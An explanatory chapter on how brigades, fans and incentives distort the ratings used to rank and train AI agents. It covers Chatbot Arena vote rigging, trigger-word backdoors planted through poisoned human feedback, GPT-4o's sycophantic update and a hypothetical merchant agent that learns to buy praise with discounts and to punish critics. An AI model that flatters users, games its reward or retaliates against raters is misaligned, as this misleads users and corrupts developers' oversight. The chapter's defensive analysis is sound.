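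John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why a barrier of this kind is needed. He considered a network without a central authority, where computers can identify one another only through messages. A computer can test whether two identities belong to different machines by giving each a task that uses up a machine's resources, such as a hard puzzle. But an attacker whose computer is ten times as powerful as the weakest honest one can solve ten puzzles at once and pass as ten machines. The tests must also run at the same time, or one machine can complete them one after another under different names.

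The members could instead accept anyone whom enough existing members vouch for, but a few false identities that get in can then vouch for more. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

A game company is a central authority, so the result does not rule out a defense. The company can, for example, tie each account to a payment or a phone number, but someone with enough money or phones can still have several accounts. Such requirements also don't stop a guild of 60 real people from rating together.

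### False profiles in recommender systems

Researchers first measured the effect of fake raters in recommender systems, which learn from ratings much as an agent would. A shilling attack adds false user profiles to make the system recommend an item more often (a push attack) or less often (a nuke attack).

Many early recommenders predicted a person's rating of a film from the ratings of people with similar taste. Suppose the system averages the ratings of the 20 most similar people who have rated a film, and the average is 3 stars. If false profiles that give 5 stars take seven of the 20 places, the prediction rises to 3.7. For an obscure film that only five similar people have rated, ten false profiles raise it from 3 to 4.3. The effect depends on how many false profiles appear to share the person's taste, so an attacker can succeed with far fewer accounts than a majority of all users.

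Shyong Lam and John Riedl tested attacks by groups of false profiles on a large set of film ratings in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004). False profiles that stayed close to each film's average rating did more damage than profiles with random ratings, and films with few ratings were especially vulnerable. Systems that compared items were less affected than systems that compared people. The usual measures of accuracy hardly changed during an attack, because predictions for films that weren't targeted stayed about as accurate as before.

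Bamshad Mobasher, Robin Burke and colleagues extended this work in *Toward Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2007). They found that systems that compare items were also vulnerable to attacks aimed at one segment of users, such as fans of a genre. Systems that also used information about the items themselves were more robust. In their experiments on a standard dataset of 943 people, attacks equal to a few per cent of the users (3% would be 28 profiles) could shift predictions substantially.

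Detectors look for profiles that are unusual in several ways at once. A common measure, which Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed in 2005, is the average over a user's ratings of:

|the user's rating − the item's average rating| / number of ratings the item has

A two-star disagreement about an item with five ratings adds 0.4 to the sum, but the same disagreement about an item with 500 ratings adds only 0.004. The measure therefore gives more weight to items that a few accounts could influence. Other measures test whether the profiles in a group are too similar.

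These methods work best when a program has produced many profiles from one template. If a profile has 100 ratings and its only false one is for the item with five ratings, that false rating gives it a score of 0.004, which may be lower than the score of an honest person with odd taste. Real guild members are even harder to detect because their other ratings are sincere. These experiments also used simulated attacks, so the results show what a given number of profiles can do but not how often people attempt such attacks.

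### How one early vote changes later ones

Even a small brigade can have a large effect if other people see its votes before they cast their own. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), an experiment on a website where users vote on one another's comments. Over five months, they gave one up-vote to some of 101,281 new comments, gave one down-vote to others, and left the rest alone. Because they assigned these votes at random, differences in the comments' quality can't explain differences in the votes that followed.

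The first person to see a comment with the artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. The artificial down-votes attracted some further down-votes, but other users corrected them with up-votes, and the final ratings were about the same as for untouched comments.

So a brigade that praises an agent early may gain more than one that attacks it. But the effect varied by topic on that website, and a community that strongly dislikes an agent might not correct a false down-vote. Hiding the running total until a player has voted keeps the total from influencing the vote, but players can still discuss their votes in guild chat.

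### Votes on a chatbot leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user asks a question, gets answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better one. The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote. It ranks the chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. AI companies advertise their rankings, so some people have a strong interest in the result.

The top places are vulnerable because the differences in score are small. A lead of five points on the site's scale means that users prefer the leader about 50.7% of the time. If two chatbots had met only each other, in 10,000 contests, the leader would be ahead by about 144 votes, and 145 false votes for the other would reverse their order.

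In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues used an offline copy of the site to estimate that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences. Hiding the chatbots' names gave little protection, since the researchers could identify which chatbot had written an answer more than 95% of the time. They worked with the site's developers on countermeasures, including limits on how fast people can vote, tests for bots and a required login, which they judged would make an attack considerably more expensive.

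Min, Pang and colleagues reached a lower figure in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). In simulations with about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of new votes were enough to improve a chatbot's rank. The Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other chatbots can also move a chatbot up or down the ranking. This makes promotion faster, because any one chatbot appeared in only about 1% of contests. If a game ranked its agents from comparisons in the same way, a guild could affect an agent's position without ever rating it.

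A ranking can be fragile even when nobody is attacking it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which chatbot came first. This is a worst case because the removed votes were chosen for their influence, and losing as many at random would rarely matter so much. The result suggests treating the top few places as a tie, which would also reduce the reward for manipulating them.

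### Corrupted labels in a training set

A brigade can change a model's behaviour when developers train on its votes, whereas false votes on a leaderboard change only a chatbot's published rank. The number of labels this takes depends first on how much honest raters agree. If a share p of them prefers behaviour A and the brigade always votes for B, the vote is tied when the brigade casts a share 1 − 1/(2p) of all votes.

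| Honest raters who prefer A | Share of all votes the brigade needs |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2.0% |
| 55% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 44.4% |

A brigade can therefore easily decide questions on which players are closely split, such as whether a companion should joke more, but it will find it hard to make an agent do something that nearly everyone hates.

That protection fails if the false labels concern a situation that honest raters never see. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tested this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), assuming that some annotators secretly add a trigger word to prompts and then prefer the harmful answer. With 0.5% of the data corrupted, the reward model's accuracy at recognising the harmful answer fell from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Making the finished chatbot misbehave required corrupting at least 5% of the data. The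 later stage of training evidently weakened the effect, so a damaged reward model doesn't always produce an equally damaged agent.

Bigger models may not solve the problem. *PoisonBench* (2025), by Fu, Sharma and colleagues, compared many language models trained on corrupted preference data and found that having more parameters did not in itself make them more resistant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, reported that about 250 malicious documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The documents were text for the first stage of training, not ratings, and making a model produce gibberish is easier than subtly changing its behaviour. But Hillel and colleagues' experiment used a similar number of votes, a few hundred, to teach a chatbot false claims.

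Developers can limit how many labels any one account contributes, look for accounts that always vote together, and test the trained model on rare situations before release. They can also use bridging, which gives credit only when people who usually disagree both approve. A limit per account matters more in a game than in a large annotation project. Corrupting 5% of a commercial dataset might take dozens of paid annotators, whereas a single enthusiastic resident did a large part of Cobot's training.

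## Ratings shaped by in-game rewards, rank and rivalry

Even without a guild or a second account, a player can have two reasons to rate falsely. Someone who reports a rival may want the rival banned, which is a stake in the verdict or in what an agent learns from it (V_i in the earlier formula). Someone who earns a coin for each report has a stake in the act of rating (g_i) and may not care what happens to the player they report.

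When players benefit from a particular verdict, their ratings shift towards it. When they are rewarded for the rating itself, their ratings shift towards whatever earns the reward, so the effect depends on the reward rule. If a game rewards every report, players will report more. If it rewards only reports that others agree with, players have a reason to guess what others will say. Developers can deal with rivalry by sending cases to jurors who don't know the accused, but a poorly designed reward for those jurors can introduce a new distortion. The makers of League of Legends used such jurors, and the way they rewarded them introduced a distortion of this kind.

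### How the Tribunal worked

Riot Games opened the Tribunal, its jury of players, in North America and Western Europe in May 2011 and in South Korea in November 2012. Kotaku reported that players were filing tens of thousands of complaints a day, more than the company's staff could read. Punishing people automatically after enough reports would have taken less work, but Blackburn and Kwak (2014) note in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* that when the rival game Dota 2 muted players this way, players complained that others used it to silence the innocent.

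Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015), in *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, describe Riot's procedure:

1. After a match between two teams of five, a player could report any of the other nine, choosing one of ten categories. These included verbal abuse and "intentional feeding", which means dying on purpose to strengthen the enemy.
2. When an account had collected a few hundred reports, Riot opened a case and picked up to five of the reported matches at random.
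3. Jurors saw the chat logs, the scores, the length of each match and the reporters' comments, but no names.
4. Each juror voted to punish or pardon. About 100 to 150 people voted on a case, and the majority decided.

Jurors could also skip a case. Punishments ranged from a short suspension to a permanent ban.

Jurors never saw reports in three of the ten categories. One of these was "unskilled player", because Riot didn't punish people for playing badly. Blackburn and Kwak suspect that some players who knew this chose a punishable category instead. If so, the players' stake in the verdict affected how they labelled their reports as well as how many they filed.

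Before the launch, Riot told Kotaku that only players at level 30, the highest, could serve as jurors, and that they would not choose their cases. Jurors would also have to spend at least 60 seconds on each case and type some characters to prove they weren't programs. Riot later lowered the required level to 20 and capped jurors at 20 cases a day, according to *Governance in League of Legends* (Kou, 2014).

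Jurors who are given random cases without names have almost no chance to punish someone they hold a grudge against, but they can still enjoy punishing players in general. Kou quotes a player who wrote on a forum that voting "makes me feel good when I get to click that PUNISH key".

### Why it paid to vote "punish"

Riot at first paid jurors 5 Influence Points, a currency for buying new characters, for each vote that matched the majority. Blackburn and Kwak valued this payment at about two US cents. Riot also planned to remove jurors who regularly voted with the minority.

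Kwak and colleagues collected the verdicts in April 2013 and counted 1,224,085 punishments and 236,825 pardons, so 83.8% of cases ended in punishment. A juror who voted "punish" every time without reading anything would have earned an average of about 4.2 IP per case (0.838 × 5). The table compares this juror with two who read for five minutes per case, assuming all three judge 20 cases a day.

| Juror | Votes that match the majority | Time spent | IP per day | IP per hour |
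|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always votes "punish" after the 60-second minimum | 83.8% | 20 minutes | 84 | 251 |
| Reads carefully and matches the majority 90% of the time | 90% | 100 minutes | 90 | 54 |
| Reads carefully and always matches it | 100% | 100 minutes | 100 | 60 |

Even a juror with perfect foresight would earn only 16 IP more per day, or about six cents, for an extra 80 minutes of work. The minimum reading time slowed careless jurors down but couldn't ensure that anyone read.

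Jurors who read the cases still had a reason to lean towards punishment. Before opening a case, a juror knows that the chance of a "punish" verdict is 83.8%, or odds of about 5.2 to 1. To earn the most, the juror should vote "pardon" only if the contents are more than 5.2 times as likely to appear in a case that ends in a pardon as in one that ends in a punishment. A juror who voted "pardon" because of mild doubts about someone's guilt would therefore earn less on average.

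This behaviour can also reinforce itself, because each extra careless juror who always votes "punish" makes punishment more common, and so makes careless voting earn more. If a fifth of jurors vote this way, 62.5% of the others must favour a pardon for the accused to get one. If two fifths do, the figure is 83%. More sophisticated reward rules, known as peer prediction, also compare raters with one another but try to make honest answers earn the most.

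A high rate of punishment doesn't prove that any of this happened, since people with hundreds of reports against them are likely to have done something wrong. The Korean Tribunal opened after Riot had stopped paying jurors, yet it punished 85.0% of the accused, compared with 80.9% in North America and 86.0% in Western Europe. The regions differ in other ways, but the Korean figure shows that jurors can punish at this rate without being paid.

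### What happened when Riot stopped paying

In September 2012 Riot announced that it would end the payments. Riot designer Jeffrey Lin wrote in the announcement, reproduced in Moobeat's *New Tribunal Features*, that the vast majority of jurors did not come for the currency, IP. He said that those who came to improve the community were the most accurate and that those who came only for IP tended to be the least accurate.

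Riot gave no figures in the announcement and didn't explain how it knew why people had come. The finding is also a correlation. Rewards may have made jurors careless, or they may have attracted people who were already careless. Ending the rewards could help in either case, by removing a reason not to read or by driving away jurors who didn't read.

Riot replaced the currency with information and rank. A page called the Justice Review showed jurors how their cases had ended, how many toxic players they had helped to remove, and their longest run of correct votes. A planned ladder called the Halls of Justice would list the top 1,000 jurors, with bonus points for runs of correct votes. Surrender at 20 (2012) reported that, as of October 2012, the ladder still wasn't ready, and Riot had adjusted how it calculated accuracy and reset everyone's rating to 1200.

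Lin called the change an experiment that would measure the number of jurors, their accuracy and how efficiently the Tribunal removed toxic players. *Q&A with Riot's Jeffrey Lin, Ph.D* (Cummings, 2013) gives results only for the number of jurors, although accuracy had been the reason for the change. The number fell by 10% during 30 days without currency, then rose by 99% after the Justice Review appeared. Lin concluded that jurors wanted to make a difference, not to earn money. However, publicity or growth in the game may have contributed to the increase, because the figures only compare jurors before and after the Justice Review.

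The new system also kept part of the old incentive. Because 83.8% of cases ended in punishment, a juror who always voted "punish" would average about five correct votes between mistakes. Skipped cases didn't break a run, so a juror who wanted a long one could skip any case that looked doubtful. People may compete for a place in a ranking even if it brings them no reward, as with Cobot's list of playmates.

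### What "accuracy" meant

According to Ten Ton Hammer's *How the Tribunal System Works*, a juror's published score was the percentage of their votes that matched the verdict Riot treated as correct. Before the launch, Riot had said it would assume that the majority was right. On this measure, a careless juror who always voted "punish" would score 83.8%, while a careful juror who recognized that a player was innocent would be marked wrong if most jurors had voted to punish.

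Riot's support staff reviewed every case during the Tribunal's early years and rarely overturned unanimous verdicts, according to a company announcement reposted in League of Balkan's *New Updates to the Tribunal* (2013). But the staff were approving verdicts that jurors had already reached, which is a weaker check on the jurors than judging the cases afresh.

According to Blackburn and Kwak, Lin also said in a 2013 talk that the jurors and Riot's own team agreed about 80% of the time, and that the team was less lenient. If the team would have punished even more than 83.8% of the accused, a juror who always voted "punish" would have agreed with the team more often than the Tribunal did. This assumes that both figures cover the same mix of cases, which the report of the talk doesn't establish.

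Riot took the Tribunal down in early 2014, supposedly for maintenance, and had an automated system hand out chat restrictions and bans within hours. Lin later said, according to Kotaku (2015), that jurors had become biased towards punishment because they saw only bad behaviour, and that verdicts came too slowly to teach offenders anything. He promised an improved version, but in *Will Tribunal Return?* (2018) Riot Games said the Tribunal was not coming back any time soon and called the old system "sometimes wildly inaccurate", especially while it rewarded jurors.

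The 2018 statement says jurors received a reward for each "successful" penalty, whereas earlier accounts say they earned IP for any vote with the majority, including a pardon. If the 2018 statement is right, the incentive was even worse, because jurors could never earn anything by voting to pardon.

Riot also said that it used the Tribunal as one basis for its models for detecting abusive chat. The Tribunal is therefore an actual example of training an AI moderator on players' votes, although Riot did not explain which verdicts it used or whether it corrected them.

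### Reports from teammates and opponents

The jurors worked from reports by people who had just won or lost a match with the accused. Kwak and colleagues examined 10.9 million of these reports, from 6.0 million matches. Up to nine people could report the accused after a match, but the median was one report and the average was 1.8.

Most reports came from teammates, who had more to complain about because a player who feeds the enemy ruins the match for their side and helps the other. In Western Europe, only teammates reported the accused player for assisting the enemy in about 200,000 matches, while only opponents did so in 12,106.

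To look for bias, the researchers chose offensive player names, an offence that affects both teams equally. Only opponents complained in 23,966 matches, and only teammates in 16,339. Kwak and colleagues interpret this as favouritism towards one's own side, but part of the gap arises because the accused has five opponents and only four teammates. If everyone were equally likely to complain, there would be about 1.25 opponent-only matches for each teammate-only match. The actual ratio was 1.47, so each opponent was only about a sixth more willing to report than each teammate.

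Asking for reports had a much larger effect. The researchers checked 580,480 matches that involved feeding or helping the enemy to see whether anyone had used the word "report" in the chat visible to both teams. When someone had, the odds that an opponent filed a report were 16.37 times as high. The probability rises by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if opponents filed reports in 5% of such matches without a request, an odds ratio of 16.37 would raise this to 46%, about nine times as many.

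The requests for reports were not random, and players probably make them most often when the behaviour is flagrant. Still, many opponents reported a feeder after a request, even though they benefit from having one on the other team. A developer who uses the number of reports to measure how bad someone's behaviour was will partly be measuring whether anyone asked for reports.

Neutral jurors disagreed with the players who had been present in a sizable minority of cases, pardoning 16.2% of the accused overall and 26.1% of Koreans whose most common charge was spamming the chat. Norms also differed by region, with jurors pardoning 17.1% of reports of abusive language in Korea, 14.3% in North America and 9.7% in Western Europe. If Riot had trained a moderator to treat everyone with enough reports as guilty, about one label in six would have been wrong by the jurors' standard. Single reports are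 probably even less reliable, because these players had all collected hundreds.

However, neutral jurors may not correct every bias of the players in a match. In matches with reports of feeding or helping the enemy, the accused player's team won less than 15% of the time. Kwak and colleagues expected jurors to pardon players on losing teams more often, because they thought angry losers would file many unfair reports, but jurors pardoned these players less often. Players on losing teams may have behaved worse, or jurors may have judged them more harshly because they could see the score.

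### A classifier trained on the verdicts

Blackburn and Kwak used the same cases to train a classifier to predict jurors' decisions. The classifier used 534 features of a case, such as how often the accused had died, how many teammates had reported them, and how pleasant the words in the chat were.

The researchers summarise the results as about 80% for telling guilt from innocence and 88% for recognising clear innocence, meaning cases that an overwhelming majority of jurors pardoned. The figure for clear guilt was 75%. These figures measure how well the classifier ranks cases, not the share of verdicts it gets right. The first means that, given one punished and one pardoned player chosen at random, the classifier gives the punished one the higher score about 80% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. A program that labelled everyone guilty would also achieve only 50%, even though it would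 give the right verdict in 81% of the North American cases.

The classifier did best when trained only on cases where jurors had overwhelmingly agreed. When the researchers trained it on North American cases and tested it on Western European ones, it was worse at predicting verdicts overall but still recognised clear innocence about as well.

Blackburn and Kwak suggested that such a classifier could replace the jurors with no real loss of accuracy, since its 80% matched the jurors' 80% agreement with Riot's staff. But the two figures measure different things, and a classifier trained on the jurors' decisions adds its own errors to theirs. If a classifier agreed with the jurors on 80% of cases, the jurors agreed with the staff on 80%, and their errors were independent, the classifier would agree with the staff on only 68% (0.8 × 0.8, plus 0.2 × 0.2 for cases where two errors cancel out).

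A model trained on verdicts also learns from whatever influenced them. The most informative feature was the tone of the accused's own messages, followed by the number of teammates who had reported verbal abuse. For intentional feeding, reports from opponents predicted an overwhelming vote to punish better than reports from teammates did, and opponents reported far more often when someone asked them to. Worse behaviour may explain both the requests and the verdicts. But if the classifier gives weight to the number of reports itself, players can raise someone's predicted guilt by asking others to report them, even when jurors no longer decide the cases.

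Some of the North American and European verdicts date from the period when Riot paid jurors to agree, and the classifier could not distinguish votes cast after reading the case from votes cast for the two-cent payment. It also couldn't learn about anything missing from the case files, such as the chat before and after a match. One player told Kou that he had saved his abuse for those times because he thought nobody could see it.

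### Stars for writing what a model expects

The Tribunal's jurors earned points for agreeing with other people. In LIGHT, a text game from Facebook's AI researchers, players earned stars when a model gave their words a high probability. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues used the game to train the agents that players talked to (*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, 2020). This is direct evidence about learning from players, but the agents learned from what players wrote, not from their ratings.

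In each conversation, a player and an agent played characters in a fantasy world, such as a thief or a queen, and took six turns each. The agent chose its replies from a list of lines that the researchers had checked for offensive language. After each turn, a scoring model ranked the player's message against a large set of other possible messages by how well it fitted the conversation. Players got four stars for a message in the top 100, three for the top 1,000, two for the top 2,000, and otherwise one. A leaderboard added up the stars, and a high score in one conversation earned a badge.

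The researchers then trained new agents on the players' messages and put these agents into the game. By the time they stopped to analyse the results, 13,188 people had played. Their only cost for collecting messages was advertising, which was about a fifth of what they had paid crowdworkers per message. All the agents had first learned from 1.5 billion examples of text from Reddit. The table shows which conversations the agents were trained on next, and how often each agent picked the real next message from a set of 20.

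| Training data | Crowdworkers' conversations | Crowdworkers' conversations in new locations | Players' conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: crowdworkers only | 87.1% | 82.4% | 81.6% |
| Round 2: plus 50,982 examples from players | 87.7% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| Round 3: plus another 180,010 | 87.7% | 83.5% | 87.6% |

Players also responded slightly better to the new agents. Adding the first batch of game data raised the share of players who chose to continue after a conversation by 1.3 percentage points (±0.7). Most agents kept between 68% and 75% of players. Larger models made fewer mistakes but lost more players, apparently because they were more boring.

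The stars make part of this process circular. The scoring model, which was the same kind of model as the agents, rewarded players for messages it already predicted, and those messages then became training data for later agents. Suppose a traveller asks an innkeeper for a room. A player who answers "That will be two coins" might get four stars, while a player who invents a feud between the inn's two ghosts might get one, even if most people would prefer the feud. Players who wanted to climb the leaderboard would learn to write the dull answer, and the next agent would be trained on it.

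The researchers also used the same score to choose the tests on players' conversations, keeping only complete conversations with at least nine stars. The gain from 81.6% to 87.6% therefore measures improvement at predicting messages that a similar model had already scored as fairly likely. The results on crowdworkers' conversations and the share of players who continued don't depend on the stars, and both improved by much less. Some of that difference is expected, since the new data came from players and would help most with conversations like theirs.

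Shuster and colleagues also tried filtering the training data by stars. With equal amounts of data, conversations with more stars produced better agents. The gain was largest on the star-selected test, but accuracy on the crowdworkers' conversations also rose, from 86.6% to 87.1%, so the score did measure something useful. Discarding the low-scoring data still made the agents worse, because those messages had helped them predict even the highly rated ones. Accuracy on players' conversations fell from 87.1% to 86.7% without conversations below six stars, and to 85.4% without those below nine.

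Players wrote differently from the crowdworkers, using "ur" 93 times as often, for example. This doesn't show that they ignored the stars, because the scoring model may have been trained on such slang from Reddit. The researchers did not compare players who saw stars with players who didn't, so the stars' effect on players' writing is unknown.

### When the people who rate are rated back

Raters also have a stake when the people they rate can rate them back. The best evidence comes from the auction site eBay and applies to games by analogy. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other publicly, and each could see the other's rating before responding.

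Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined about 700,000 sales from 2006 and 2007. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left a rating. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49% of sales (0.7 × 0.7), but both did in 64%. Sellers rated 87% of buyers who had already rated them, compared with 51% of those who had not.

Some of this was an exchange of favours, as when a seller offered a good rating in return for one, and some was revenge. When buyer and seller both gave bad or neutral ratings, the seller rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who gave a bad rating typically did so within a day of receiving one, but took about three days if the buyer had praised them. Buyers who feared retaliation had a reason to stay silent, which made bad sellers look better than they were.

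A site could fix this by hiding both ratings until each side had rated or the deadline had passed, or by letting buyers give ratings that sellers couldn't answer. RentACoder, a marketplace for programmers, started hiding ratings this way in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but programmers also received fewer ratings.

Bolton and colleagues compared the repairs in a laboratory market with 192 students. The buyers always paid, so sellers had no honest reason to rate them badly. Hiding the ratings reduced the share of buyers who left one from about 80% to 68%, whereas adding a one-sided rating hardly changed it. The one-sided rating raised the total gains from trade by 27%. Hiding the ratings raised them by 16%, too small an increase to distinguish from chance. eBay added one-sided ratings of sellers in spring 2007, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from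 giving buyers negative ratings.

Many games have a system in which players can only praise one another, which prevents revenge ratings but not the trading of praise. League of Legends introduced one called Honor, which Lin described to Cummings as a way to reinforce good behaviour. Two friends can praise each other after every match, and a stranger can offer to praise a player in return for praise. Lin gave no figures on how often players made such trades.

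A game company could look for players trading praise the way Bolton and colleagues looked for reciprocity. If players praise 20% of their teammates independently, two teammates should praise each other about 4% of the time. A rate of 15% would suggest that players were responding to each other, though a good match can also leave both sincerely pleased. Better evidence of a trade would be a pair who praise each other every evening, even after matches when one of them played terribly.

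AI agents can create the same problem if they have something to give players. Suppose a merchant agent learns from players' thumbs up, and 60% of customers approve of its service at normal prices but 80% do after a surprise discount. Training will teach it to give discounts, whether or not its service improves. If it can also see who rated it badly, it may learn that charging those players more discourages complaints. Developers can prevent this retaliation by hiding individual ratings from the agent, much as RentACoder hid them from its users. Hiding ratings wouldn't stop the discounts, because the agent gives them before the player rates it.

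## Fandom: ratings that express attachment

A player who praises a merchant in return for a discount may stop when the discounts stop, but a fan carries on because the praise is sincere. Fans share an attachment to their favourite that outlasts any one encounter.

Fans of a companion agent differ from a brigade because thousands of them will rate it highly without being asked, although they are also easy to recruit. They differ from griefers because they wish the agent well. Their ratings are honest answers from long-standing players, so a filter for lies or new accounts may not flag them.

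Suppose players rate a companion called Wren from one to five stars after each evening's play. An ordinary player gives four stars for a good evening and two for a bad one. A fan notices the same difference but adds three stars out of affection. The totals would be seven and five, but the scale stops at five, so both evenings get five stars and the ratings no longer show which behaviour was better. If the fan also takes three stars off a rival companion, the rival gets one star for good and bad evenings alike.

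Comparisons solve part of this problem. When a fan compares two things that Wren did, affection adds the same amount to both, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference. Affection doesn't cancel when the fan compares Wren with a rival, or compares the old Wren with an updated one, because the fan is attached to the old Wren. The problem with updates matters most for an agent that keeps learning, since every round of training produces one.

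When the company behind Replika, an app that provides AI companions, removed erotic role-play in 2023, users described the change as their companion's death, according to a study cited in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). All the evidence on fans comes from chatbots, award votes and music playlists, so it applies to agents in persistent worlds by analogy.

### A fan vote between two games

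Fans alone decide the Players' Voice prize at The Game Awards, an annual ceremony. On 5 December 2022, Sonic Frontiers looked certain to win. Genshin Impact drew level overnight, according to PC Gamer's *Sonic Frontiers fans and Genshin Impact fans go to war*. Lyons (2022) reported in *Sonic Frontiers and Genshin Impact are currently fighting over a Game Award* that Genshin Impact had 53% of the vote and Sonic Frontiers had 33% on 7 December. The other three games shared 14%, although one of them was Elden Ring, which won Game of the Year at the same ceremony.

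Genshin Impact won. The lead disappeared in one night, which suggests that the result depended on how many fans each side could mobilise, though Genshin's players may also have thought it the best of the five. Some may have voted out of hostility. PC Gamer's *Genshin Impact emerges victorious in the bitter Game Awards war* reports that artwork of Sonic characters beating up Genshin characters circulated during a Chinese day of mourning, and that Genshin fans said this had spurred Chinese players to vote en masse. Each side also accused the other of using bots.

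Sonic fans alleged bribery as well. HoYoverse, which makes Genshin Impact, had given players 1,600 Primogems, an in-game currency, after the game won a different prize in 2021, according to Sportskeeda's *Genshin Impact beats Sonic Frontiers to win Player's Voice Award*. ONE Esports reported that it gave every player 800 after the 2022 win. Players got the currency whether or not they had voted, so fans as a group had a reason to want the win, but each player gained little by voting. We can't tell from the totals how many votes came from love of the game and how many from hope of a gift.

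### How far a small group of fans can move a recommender

Fans can also influence a system without voting. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested this with a model that the streaming service Deezer had used to recommend the next songs for a playlist. They trained it on about a million Spotify playlists and simulated fans who each added one song by a little-known artist to one playlist.

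The model learns which songs tend to follow which, so the position of the new song matters. Small groups did best by placing it directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Few other playlists contain that rare song, so one placement can be enough for the model to learn that the new song follows it.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured success as the share of other playlists that were recommended the song, divided by the share of playlists the fans controlled. The table shows their results converted back into shares of playlists.

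| Playlists the fans control | Receive the song if fans place it after the rarest song | Receive the song if fans place it at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0.46% | 0% |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 1.64% | 0.34% |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 2.15% | 0.86% |

With only 200 playlists, the fans got about 23 times their proportional share of recommendations. Random placement is closer to what fans would do without a plan, since each would put a favourite song wherever it seemed to fit. It had no effect for the smallest group but worked for larger ones, though results varied widely between runs. A small fandom must therefore coordinate to influence such a system, but a large one may not need to if its members like the same thing.

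The fans did little harm to anyone else. Even when they controlled more than 3% of the playlists, the song displaced one that the listener would have wanted in fewer than 15% of cases, and no particular artist lost much. But the simulation chose the fans' playlists at random, whereas real fans of an artist tend to share other tastes too. A recommender also has room for many songs, but an innkeeper agent has only one personality at a time, so if its fans get the one they like, everyone else gets it too, whether or not they like it.

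### What users' thumbs taught GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

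The company didn't publish the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings score them at 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.66. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, even though the users' ratings haven't changed.

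Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Part of the problem was that OpenAI used thumbs up and down both in training and among the measures in the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on those measures.

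After restoring the earlier version, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch. It would also let problems with a model's personality or honesty block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, listen more to expert testers, and try some updates on volunteers first. OpenAI had said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help if people tire of flattery, but it will help less if flattery makes them fond of the model, because fond users stay satisfied.

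### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Many users were attached to GPT-4o, though those who gave a thumbs up in April 2025 weren't necessarily among them. On 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Lai recounts that one student told OpenAI's chief executive the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

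In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could pass sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. This time, protests did not reverse the decision.

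The campaigners have asked for less and less since then, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked the company to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or at least to promise not to delete them. On 7 October, a supporter published another proposal for releasing the weights. By 11 October, the main petition had 23,930 signatures, and OpenAI had not replied to the campaigners. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI will remove it on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

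For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. About 40% of the posts with interpretable text gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. The table shows how common each reason was among those posts. A post could count under two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
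|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
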